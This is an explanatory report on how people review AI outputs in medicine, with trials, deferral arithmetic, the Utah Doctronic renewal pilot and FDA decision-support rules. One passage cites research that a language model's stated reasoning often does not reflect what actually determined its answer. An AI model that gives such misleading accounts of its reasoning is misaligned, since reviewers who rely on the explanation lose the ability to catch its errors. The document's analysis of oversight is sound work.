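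Comparing independent answers reveals an error only when the answers differ. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, the model and the reviewer each got 500 wrong, including about 169 that both got wrong. If each case has only two possible answers, they disagree on about 662 cases. Reviewing those cases more closely could remove up to 331 of the model's errors, but the comparison would miss the 169 shared errors because the answers match.

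In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested a design of this kind with 70 US doctors, nearly all of them in internal medicine. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse a written case and then write a synthesis of where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, with a critique of each diagnosis. In one group, 27 doctors saw the AI's analysis before giving their own answers. In the other, 43 doctors answered first, pasted their answers into the system with the case, and then kept or revised them. Each doctor had an hour for up to six cases.

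| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources only | 75% |
| Doctors who answered before seeing the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first and doctors who answered first both scored significantly higher than doctors without AI, but neither group did better than the AI alone. The 3-point difference between the two groups could be due to chance, and the trial was designed to detect only a difference of about 10 points. For the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first (95 per cent confidence interval 1.1 to 16). When the doctors who answered first then saw the AI's analysis, their scores on these decisions rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

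The AI's answers were less independent of the doctor's than Everett and colleagues intended. They told the model to ignore the doctor's answers, but in a sample of cases where it had received them, its own list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when the AI went first. A hospital could avoid this problem by running the model before anyone enters the doctor's opinion.

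The 75 per cent baseline is the doctors' average score before they saw the AI's analysis. No group of doctors reconsidered their answers without AI, so some of the improvement to 82 per cent may have come from thinking again.

The cases and scoring were the same as in Goh's trial, where ordinary access to GPT-4 made almost no difference. Everett and colleagues credit their structured workflow for the better result, but only 8 per cent of their doctors had never used generative AI, compared with 32 per cent in Goh's trial. Their trial also used the AI's real output with no planted errors, so it does not show which order is better for catching the AI's mistakes.

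### Warnings and explanations

Another approach is to warn reviewers when an answer looks doubtful. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 72 doctors, described in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. According to the trial's ClinicalTrialsFinder listing, participants needed Pakistani medical registration and at least ten hours of training with language models. They worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained serious planted errors.

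Doctors in the trial's treatment group saw a general reminder of how accurate ChatGPT is on benchmarks. For each case, they also saw an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light, based on the average judgement of three language models from different families. Their diagnostic reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than those of doctors who saw only the recommendations (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

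In the group's earlier trial, planted errors had lowered scores by 14 points, so the warnings may recover a useful part of the loss. This comparison is rough because the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. The new trial cannot show which part of the warning worked. The traffic light also did some of the checking itself, and it would give false reassurance about an error that all three models missed. In ordinary use, where far fewer than half of the recommendations contain serious errors, doctors might learn to ignore the light.

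Explanations are meant to help reviewers judge an AI system's answer for themselves. Spitzer and colleagues asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases from images and short descriptions. One group had no AI, and the others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats.

| What the radiologists saw | Model's accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy, in points (95% interval) | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
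|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% for the top choice | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the accompanying explanation was right or wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so doctors stop considering anything else. They also conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors spot the model's errors.

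The figures support that conclusion only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a bare diagnosis. Some of the improvement may have come from the model's accuracy, since it got one more case right when it reasoned step by step. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for accuracy, but there was no significant effect in cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format. Each group had only 23 to 30 radiologists, and no patient's care depended on their answers.

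A model's explanation is also not independent evidence. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) cites research showing that a language model's stated reasoning often does not reflect what determined its answer. A reviewer can check the reasoning against the patient's scan, but persuasive reasoning is not a substitute for examining the scan.

### Selective deferral

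Selective deferral sends a person only the cases where the model is unsure, which leaves more time for each one. It works as follows:

1. The model gives an answer and a confidence score for each case.
2. The developer takes cases with known answers and chooses a threshold for the score.
3. In use, the model's answer takes effect if its confidence is at or above the threshold. Otherwise the case goes to a person.
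4. The developer checks the chosen threshold on new cases before relying on it.

The system is autonomous above the threshold and provides decision support below it. Its autonomous part has a coverage, which is the share of all cases that the model answers, and a selective risk, which is the model's average loss on those cases. If every error counts equally, selective risk is the error rate on the answered cases. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) warns that accuracy on the answered cases means little unless the developer also reports coverage. A model could be 99 per cent accurate by answering only the easiest tenth of cases.

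Suppose a model would get 200 of 1,000 cases wrong if it answered them all. The developer sets the threshold so that the model answers 700 and sends the other 300 to a reviewer, who gets 90 per cent of them right.

| Quality of the confidence score | Coverage | Errors in the 700 answered cases | Selective risk | Errors in the 300 reviewed cases | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good: most errors get low confidence | 70% | 35 | 5% | 30 | 65 |
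| Useless: confidence is unrelated to accuracy | 70% | 140 | 20% | 30 | 170 |

The model's accuracy, the coverage and the reviewer's workload are the same in both rows, but more than twice as many errors remain when the score is useless. The reviewer then spends most of the time on cases the model got right, while 140 errors take effect without review.

Even the good result depends on how accurately the reviewer judges the cases the model passes on, which are probably harder than average. If the reviewer got only 75 per cent of them right, the total would rise from 65 errors to 110. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) assumes that reviewers are always right, which would give a total of 35.

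A confidence score can be well calibrated and still be useless for deciding which cases to send to a human. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. A model that is right in 80 per cent of cases and always reports 80 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its score is the same for right and wrong answers. Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025) add in *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* that a common measure of calibration can rank models incorrectly, because the result depends on how the evaluator groups the scores.

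In *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026), a medical decision-support system was right in 71.5 per cent of cases when it answered all of them. When it sent the least certain 27.7 per cent to review, it was right in 84.4 per cent of the rest. The cases sent to review included about 861 of its 1,425 errors. The remaining 564 would still take effect unchecked.

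#### Equal accuracy, different workloads

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much human review different AI agents need. Sixteen systems audited 750 patient records, answering questions such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The researchers chose each system's threshold on half of the records and used the other half to test, with 95 per cent confidence, whether the system and a reviewer together would be right at least 76 per cent of the time.

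| System | Accuracy alone | Cases needing review | Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 68% |

A useless score would give 50 per cent in the last column. GPT-5.4 would need 96 more reviews per 1,000 audits than Sonnet 5, although the two systems are almost equally accurate. The published figures imply that about 78 per cent of the GPT-5.4 answers that took effect without review were right, compared with about 84 per cent for Sonnet 5.

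Chatrath and colleagues assumed that a reviewer would get 90 per cent of the cases right, but nobody reviewed them. Sonnet 5 would still meet the target if the reviewer got only 68 per cent right, while GPT-5.4 would need a reviewer who got about 81 per cent right.

The size of the gap also depends on which thresholds are available. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different confidence values, and it could meet the requirement only if every case went to review. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen had the better confidence score. Yet Qwen needed review in 61.9 per cent of cases and MiniMax in 33.9 per cent, because Qwen's nearest usable threshold was much stricter than necessary. A buyer should therefore compare systems at several reliability targets.

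### When checking means doing the work again

Relins and Birks, who write about AI in policing, argue that human review makes little sense for many uses of language models. With a narrow tool, such as one that scores the risk of reoffending, the reviewer adds context the tool lacks without having to repeat its calculation. But when a language model summarises a long case file, the reviewer has to read the file to find a fact missing from the summary. Proper review then takes the time the model was supposed to save, and quick review provides little protection.

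This is a strong objection to reviewing every output of that kind, but it is weaker when some errors are easier to find than to avoid. A reviewer can check a quotation against its source without rewriting the summary. Wang and colleagues found that records of failed agent runs usually contained evidence against the error, and they conclude that independent judges who read this unused evidence could catch many failures. But a reviewer may see nothing wrong in a summary that leaves out a crucial witness.

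An organisation can also have staff redo a random sample of the work. If a fault makes 2 per cent of summaries wrong and staff redo 50 a day, they have a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one error on the first day and a 95 per cent chance within three days, provided they recognise every error they see. Sampling therefore works well for detecting a faulty system, but it does little for the people in unsampled cases. If staff redo 5 per cent of the work, they can correct at most about 5 per cent of the errors.

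Aiming review at suspect cases can catch more errors for the same effort. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) describes a method for correcting datasets in which an AI judge checks each entry. People start with the entries that the judge rejects or is unsure about and leave those it accepts until last, so accuracy rises fastest at the beginning of the review. This method has the same weakness as selective deferral, since confident, fluent errors are reviewed last. Staff can estimate the number of such errors by also redoing a random sample of the accepted entries.

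Another option is to select cases for review by risk. Kasneci and Kasneci propose automating low-risk actions, showing a person the evidence and requiring their confirmation for medium-risk ones, and requiring independent verification for high-risk ones. Relins and Birks reply that the stakes are often unclear in advance. An incident summary may look like routine paperwork until a supervisor uses it to decide whether a child needs protection. Selecting by risk is therefore easier when an output leads to one known action, such as a payment, than when it is a document that other people may reuse.

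## Testing a system before and after the human is removed

As with supervised driving, a model's record while clinicians correct some of its errors does not show how it would perform alone. A product that moves from decision support to autonomy therefore needs two sets of tests, one with clinicians and one without.

### Team tests and standalone tests

The usual first test of a decision-support tool is a reader study. Several clinicians judge the same cases with and without the tool, some weeks apart so that they forget the cases, and researchers compare each clinician's two sets of answers. Reader studies are fairly cheap, but the clinicians know that their answers won't affect any patient's care. A trial in clinical practice gives stronger evidence. Researchers randomly assign patients, clinicians or clinics to work with or without the tool, and then count missed diagnoses, unnecessary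 treatment and harm.

An autonomous system needs a standalone test, which compares the model's own output with a reference more reliable than one clinician's opinion. This test cannot replace a test of people using the system, or vice versa. In Goh's trial, GPT-4 alone did better than doctors with access to it, but in Roemer's study, students using ChatGPT did better than ChatGPT alone.

An autonomous system also has to recognise cases it should not handle, such as a blurred photograph or a prescription in someone else's name. Testers can give it such cases and count how many it answers anyway. They should also count how often it refuses cases it could have handled, because a person has to deal with each refusal.

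### LumineticsCore

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye. It can cause blindness, but treatment works well if the disease is caught early. In 2018, US regulators authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to detect it without a clinician interpreting the images. A staff member in a primary-care clinic photographs both eyes. The system then advises referral to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months, or reports that the images are not good enough.

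Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested an autonomous system for detecting diabetic retinopathy in a trial that enrolled 900 people with diabetes but no known retinopathy at ten primary-care sites. They compared the system's results with a specialist reading centre's grading of more detailed images of the same eyes. They set the accuracy thresholds in advance.

| Measure | Threshold | Result (95% interval) |
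|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: share of people with the disease whom the system detected | 85% | 87.2% (81.8–91.2) |
| Specificity: share of people without it whom the system cleared | 82.5% | 90.7% (88.3–92.7) |
| Share of people for whom the system gave a result | None given here | 96.1% (94.6–97.3) |

The observed rates passed both thresholds, but the interval for sensitivity extends below the 85 per cent target, so the true sensitivity could be lower than that. The system cleared 581 people, 25 of whom had the disease, and no clinician was there to notice. The main protection for those 25 is the next annual test, which works only if they return for it and the disease progresses slowly.

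The trial is now mainly of historical interest, because later studies tested what happens when clinics use the system. In the ACCESS trial, Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomised 164 young people with diabetes to either an autonomous eye examination at their diabetes clinic or a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the first group completed an examination, compared with 22 per cent of the second. For many patients, the realistic alternative to the system is no examination, and a standalone accuracy test cannot measure the benefit of being examined. That benefit still depends on people after the examination, and only 64 per cent of those with an abnormal result went on to see a specialist.

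LumineticsCore now has competitors, and clinics use such systems in routine care. Adoption was slow at first. Wu and colleagues (2023) found about 15,000 US insurance claims for autonomous retinal examinations by June 2023, although tens of millions of Americans have diabetes.

### Fewer readers per mammogram

The MASAI breast-screening trial removed one of the two usual readers for most women in its AI group. Software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists saw the score and the software's marks on suspicious areas.

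Gommers and colleagues published the latest results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The results concern interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds. These matter because a cancer that both the AI and the radiologist miss will eventually become apparent, even if nobody suspected an error.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
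| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20 per cent higher. The result narrowly excludes an increase of that size, but it does not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

MASAI is strong evidence that one radiologist with this software can replace two for most women. A radiologist read every examination, so the trial did not test whether the software can replace both. The AI group had fewer readers and also had marks on the images, so the trial cannot separate the effects of these two changes. The trial used one AI system in one region of Sweden, and other screening programmes may get different results.

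### Reporting only normal chest X-rays

A developer can also remove the radiologist from only the easiest reports. Oxipit's ChestLink, which received European certification in 2022, can report a chest X-ray as normal when its confidence is high. It sends all other X-rays to a radiologist. Because it never diagnoses pneumonia or a tumour by itself, the main error it can make is to report an abnormal X-ray as normal.

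Plesner and colleagues (2023) estimated what a system of this kind would do with X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. Radiologists had already reported the images, so no patient's care depended on the AI.

| Type of X-ray | Total | AI would report as normal |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 429 | 120 |
| Abnormal | 1,100 | 10 |
| Critical, included among the abnormal | 617 | 1 |

The AI flagged 99.1 per cent of the abnormal X-rays, more than the radiologists' original reports did. But it would have issued only 130 reports by itself, and ten of those (about 8 per cent) would have been wrong. The error rate is high because most of the patients had abnormal X-rays. If the same system read 1,000 X-rays in a clinic where 80 per cent were normal, it would report about 226 by itself and get about two wrong (just under 1 per cent).

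Limiting the task therefore limits the kinds of error and the number of patients exposed to them. It also limits the benefit, since the radiologists in the Danish hospitals would still have read more than nine in ten of the X-rays. Buyers need to test the system on their own patients, because the error rate among unchecked reports can vary widely with the mix of patients, even when sensitivity stays the same.

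### Utah's three phases

Utah began a prescription-renewal pilot in January 2026 with an AI system from the company Doctronic, and planned to remove doctors from individual decisions in stages. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, describes a list of 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The state has since removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from the list.

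The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out how a renewal works:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The system checks a national prescription database, Surescripts, for a more recent prescription.
3. It asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, symptoms and recent changes in health.
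4. It applies clinical guidelines and either recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a doctor.

The system cannot start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It must escalate a case if the information conflicts, the case is too complex, or the patient may have a complication from the medicine. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can send a renewal back.

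| Phase | Cases in the original agreement | Doctors' review | Kind of system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | Decision support |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards | Autonomous |
| 3 | All later patients | 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month | Autonomous |

Risk changes most between Phases 1 and 2, even though doctors review every case in both. In Phase 2, a patient may already have taken the medicine by the time a doctor finds a mistake. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes Phase 2 as a check on 10 per cent of cases, but the signed agreement requires doctors to review all of them.

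The agreement lists what the company must measure in each phase, including how often doctors agree with the AI and how often patients ask for a doctor, but it sets no pass mark for any of these measures. The state is therefore left to decide afterwards whether the results are good enough, whereas the LumineticsCore trial had a pass mark that it could have missed. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that a tool ordinarily has to meet a numeric agreement rate before it moves to lighter monitoring, and that Doctronic needs the office's approval to leave Phase 1.

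### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board asked for the pilot's immediate suspension. They argued that each renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They also objected that nobody had consulted the board. The board's head learned of the launch from the news, according to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026).

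The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan and a doctor was still approving every renewal. That answers the objection for Phase 1 but does not settle whether the system should move beyond Phase 1. The American College of Physicians urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence shows that they are safe and effective.

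The dispute is partly about what information the system has. In a memo of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) listed information that may be in a patient's full health record but that the prescription database does not reliably show, such as blood tests, blood-pressure trends, new diagnoses and notes from recent visits. Asking patients more questions would not always help, because a patient might not know that their kidneys are getting worse.

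The office replied that ordinary renewals often have the same gap. A covering doctor may approve a queue of requests without much review, and a Utah pharmacist can already give an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own records. But the memo conceded that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot treats. It recommended encouraging but not requiring patients to share their records.

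The memo is less convincing when it argues that the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, because it also proposes a blood test for patients on chlorthalidone and current laboratory results for those on the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. All three drugs were on the list.

### Which agreement rate is right

Reported agreement rates for the pilot range from 91 to more than 99 per cent because the reports measure different things. The state's data sheet for the first five months, published in May, clears up most of the confusion.

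| Rate | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 99.2% | Treatment plans that matched a clinician's in 500 urgent-care consultations before the pilot |
| 91% | Renewals recommended by the AI that the first reviewing doctor found appropriate |
| 97% | Renewals recommended by the AI that the first or second doctor found appropriate |
| 69% | Cases escalated by the AI where the doctor agreed that escalation was appropriate |

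The first figure appears in Doctronic's proposal and is not about renewals. *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (Axios, 2026) attributes a rate of more than 99 per cent to the state, but that rate probably comes from this figure. The best figure for how often a doctor agreed with a recommended renewal in the pilot is 91 per cent.

In the other 9 per cent, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the first doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second doctor then reviewed only those cases and usually thought the renewal could go ahead, which produced the 97 per cent figure. Counting approval by either doctor can only raise the rate. A second doctor might have objected to some of the 91 per cent that the first had approved.

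The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and escalated the other 28 per cent. Weighting the two agreement rates by these shares gives an overall agreement rate of about 85 per cent between the first doctor and the AI. A wrong renewal is more dangerous than an unnecessary escalation, because it can injure someone rather than waste time. In about 2 per cent of all cases, the AI recommended a renewal that neither doctor found appropriate.

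High agreement is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the system failed to learn of a new kidney problem, the doctor would probably not know about it either, and both would approve the renewal. LumineticsCore's trial avoided this weakness by basing its reference diagnoses on separate, more detailed images.

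The state later began an independent review with ten volunteer clinicians. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), citing data published by the Utah broadcaster KUER, says that 13 of the reviewed renewals raised safety concerns and that both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI. People made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. If the 13 were among these completed requests, they make up more than 2 per cent of them. A safety concern does not mean that a patient was harmed, and about three months into the pilot the state had received no reports of serious incidents.

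### What 250 cases can show

Suppose doctors review 250 renewals and find no serious error. As in the insulin trial, the true error rate could still be above zero. The 95 per cent upper bound is the error rate p at which 250 cases in a row would be free of errors only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)²⁵⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/250) ≈ 1.2%

At a serious-error rate of 1.2 per cent, 100,000 renewals would contain about 1,200 serious errors. Even if the true rate were one in 1,000, a test of 250 cases would have a 78 per cent chance of finding none.

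| Cases reviewed with no serious error | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 28 | 10% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row matters because the list covers nine groups of drugs. The original 250 cases, spread evenly, would have given about 28 per group. The state has since changed the rule so that each group needs 250 filled prescriptions before it can move to Phase 2. This is a substantial improvement, but drugs within a group still differ. Aspirin and apixaban are in the same group, and 250 renewals mostly for aspirin would provide little evidence about apixaban.

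The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every serious error. If they recognise only half, the upper bound after 250 cases in which they found none doubles to 2.4 per cent. Another assumption is that the reviewed patients resemble later ones, but people who volunteer for a new online service may be younger or healthier than those who join once it is routine.

Finally, the system has to stay the same. Doctors judged 31 per cent of the escalations overly cautious, and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. The state welcomed the caution and said it was not rushing to reduce it. If the company changes the threshold, some patients who would have gone to a doctor will get automatic renewals, and the earlier 250 cases include no approved renewals for such patients. The count should start again, at least for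 them.

### The pilot's current phase

The latest direct evidence indicates that the pilot is in Phase 1. Deseret News (2026) reported in April that the pilot had not reached 250 renewals in every drug group, and Fierce Healthcare reported that it was still in Phase 1 seven months after launch. If only renewals completed by the AI count towards the new threshold, at most two of the nine groups could have reached it by the end of September.

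The agreement's first term ended in October 2026, and extending it required a separate decision by the state. Nonalgorithmic described the service as operating on 19 November, but did not report a move to Phase 2. The published results therefore almost certainly describe a decision-support system. They show how often doctors accepted the AI's recommendations, but cannot show how safely the AI works when prescriptions go out before a doctor has seen them.

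### Monitoring when nobody reviews each case

Once doctors stop checking every renewal, errors become harder to see, though pharmacists can catch some. The agreement requires Doctronic to report complaints and any harm from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware". A patient who has a stomach bleed after an unsafe renewal of apixaban will probably go to a hospital, where the staff may not know that an AI renewed the prescription, so Doctronic may never hear about the case.

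As with case summaries, staff can check a random sample, but rare errors take longer to find. If the system makes 2,000 renewals a month and 0.5 per cent contain a serious error, there will be about ten such errors a month. Reviewing 5 per cent of renewals gives a 39 per cent chance of finding at least one that month, and reviewing 10 per cent gives a 63 per cent chance. Reviewers should use the patient's full record where they can, and should not see the AI's reasoning until they have decided. They could also check a larger share of renewals for riskier drugs, since a random sample might contain very few.

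Patient outcomes are a second source of evidence that does not depend on a reviewer recognising the error. The state could compare hospital admissions after automatic renewals with admissions after ordinary ones. If 2 per cent of patients normally go into hospital within 90 days and automatic renewal raises that to 2.5 per cent, a study needs about 14,000 patients in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The groups must also be similar, but people with no regular doctor may be more likely to use automatic renewal.

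The comparison should also include harm from missed treatment. A patient who cannot get an appointment may run out of blood-pressure tablets, so a system that makes a few wrong renewals could still reduce harm overall. In *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce promised to track whether patients get refills on time and take their medicines. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

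Changes in the system's behaviour can give an earlier warning. If the escalation rate fell from 28 to 15 per cent after a software update, the system might have improved or be approving cases it should escalate. A reviewer can find out which by examining cases that the old version would have escalated and the new one approved. For LumineticsCore, a sudden rise in unreadable images at one clinic could mean a dirty lens or a poorly trained operator. Doctronic also plans to have a language model check every conversation, but that model may miss the same problems as the first and cannot take account of facts that neither received.

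Monitoring also needs a rule for when to stop letting the system act alone. Suppose the state accepts a serious error rate of one in 1,000, reviews 200 renewals a month, and requires doctors to approve renewals again if it finds at least two serious errors in a month. A system with the accepted error rate would trigger the rule in fewer than 2 per cent of months. If the error rate rose to 1 per cent, the rule would have about a 59 per cent chance of being triggered in the first month and an 83 per cent chance within two.

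## How regulators sort systems by human involvement

In the Utah pilot, a prescription renewal counts as decision support if a doctor sees it before the pharmacy does, and as an autonomous action otherwise. Several laws draw a similar line for whole classes of product. A product may be exempt from regulation or face lighter duties if a person reviews its output. Most of these rules depend on what the reviewer is supposed to do rather than on how many errors reviewers catch.

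### The four US criteria

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if it is for diagnosing or treating disease. Congress removed some decision-support software from that category in 2016, through the 21st Century Cures Act. Software is excluded only if it meets all four of the Act's criteria. The examples come from *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA's guidance on how it interprets the criteria.

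| Criterion | What the Act requires | Consistent with the criterion | Fails the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Inputs | The software does not analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from measuring equipment | Using a radiologist's written report | Analysing the scan itself |
| 2. Information | It displays, analyses or prints medical information | Using a potassium result from the patient's record | Using genetic data with no established relevance to the recommendation |
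| 3. Recommendations | It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment | A ranked list of arthritis treatments | An insulin calculator for patients |
| 4. Independent review | It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it | A list of treatments for kidney failure that shows how the patient matches the guidelines | A list of depression treatments that leaves out the full studies behind it |

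Only the last two criteria concern the person using the software. The tool that reads photographs of moles is a device however carefully the clinician checks its score, because it analyses an image. In other cases, the classification depends on whether the user is a professional. Software that identifies which class of allergy drug would suit a patient can be exempt if it advises a doctor, but it is a device if it advises the patient directly. The FDA may still choose not to enforce the rules in that case under its other policies.

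The boundary between information and a pattern can be hard to place, and the FDA acknowledges that the two lie on a continuum. A single blood glucose test is information, while readings from a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern. The FDA treats hourly pulse and oxygen readings as a pattern, but generally not vital signs that staff take at separate appointments.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by stating who the software is for, what data it uses, and how they built and validated it. The output should also alert the user to missing or unexpected data. Some developers may need to test whether users can understand this information, but the FDA sets no minimum share of wrong recommendations that users must catch.

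Two of the guidance's examples show that disclosure can decide whether a program is regulated. Both programs rank approved treatments, one for cancer and one for depression, using a database of clinical studies. The cancer program gives doctors the study reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient, so it can be exempt. The depression program does neither, so it is a device. Its developer could apparently make it exempt by adding the missing documents, without changing the algorithm. That would lower the risk only if doctors read the documents and used them to spot bad rankings.

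### Single recommendations

The FDA's previous guidance, from 2022, treated software as a device if it gave one specific answer instead of a list of options. Critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that the agency had added conditions with no basis in the Act, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The lawyer Bradley Merrill Thompson complained that the FDA was trying to separate overconfident software from software that hedges. In Epstein Becker Green's *Bradley Merrill Thompson Quoted in Software to Predict Risk of Sepsis, Stroke*, he also objected to the idea that software can "direct" doctors, as if they had no choice.

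The January 2026 guidance only partly changes this. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) calls the change perhaps the most significant in the document, "but also a bit confusing". Software that gives a specific output or directive still fails the third criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate, and the software meets the other requirements, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. Such software is still legally a device, and its developer depends on a policy that the agency could withdraw.

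The guidance pairs examples that benefit from this leniency with similar software that does not:

| FDA does not intend to enforce the rules | FDA still regulates | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting future heart attacks and similar events from blood pressure, smoking, weight and a blood test | Predicting such an event within the next 24 hours | Urgency |
| Recommending one care pathway for chronic back pain | Recommending one for back pain after an injury | Urgency |
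| Recommending an antibiotic from symptoms, hospital stays and past antibiotics | Also analysing spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | Input |
| Summarising a radiologist's findings and suggesting a diagnosis | Also analysing the image | Input |

In practice, the developer must first judge whether only one option is appropriate. That judgement is most likely to be wrong for unusual patients, who are also the most likely to need a second option.

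Even so, the leniency may reduce safety only slightly, because the old preference for lists has weak support. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed wrong advice far more often when the model listed five diagnoses than when it gave one. The radiologists were looking at medical images, so the FDA would regulate such a tool anyway, but the result gives no reason to think that a list keeps a doctor's judgement more independent.

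### Automation bias and urgent decisions

Under the 2022 guidance, the FDA considered the level of automation and the urgency of the decision when applying the third criterion. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* explains that a high level of either suggested the software would replace a professional's judgement and might make automation bias more likely.

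Accounts of the FDA's new guidance differ because the agency issued it twice. The first version appeared on 6 January 2026. Two weeks later, Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) reported that automation bias had moved to the fourth criterion and that urgency was now part of both the third and the fourth. On 29 January the FDA reissued the document with what it called a minor correction, which deleted a reference to time-critical decisions on two pages. The current text discusses both automation bias and urgency under the fourth criterion. Two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), confirmed in the webinar *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that urgency no longer counts under the third criterion but still counts under the fourth.

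The FDA reasons that people in a hurry lack time to consider other information, and so rely more on the software. It therefore treats software for critical, time-sensitive decisions as failing the fourth criterion, no matter how well the software's recommendations are explained. The guidance cites one conference paper from 2004 for the link between urgency and automation bias. The conclusion is still reasonable, because a reviewer without time to check a recommendation cannot correct it.

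Moving urgency to the fourth criterion also limits the leniency for single recommendations, because that leniency excuses only failures under the third. A tool that predicts a heart attack within 24 hours fails the fourth criterion, so the leniency does not cover it. If urgency still counted only under the third, a developer could argue that the leniency covered such a tool.

This test covers decisions that are urgent because of the patient's condition, but not those rushed because of workload. A doctor with 80 routine recommendations to approve before lunch may spend only seconds on each, although none is urgent. In the guidance's examples of exempt software, the professional "is expected to have sufficient time and training". A developer can meet that expectation on paper without knowing how busy any particular clinic is.

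### The FDA's proposal for generative AI

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content. It asked for comments by 19 October (FDA, 2026). Many companies had expected draft guidance, but the discussion paper sets no policy or requirements (Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

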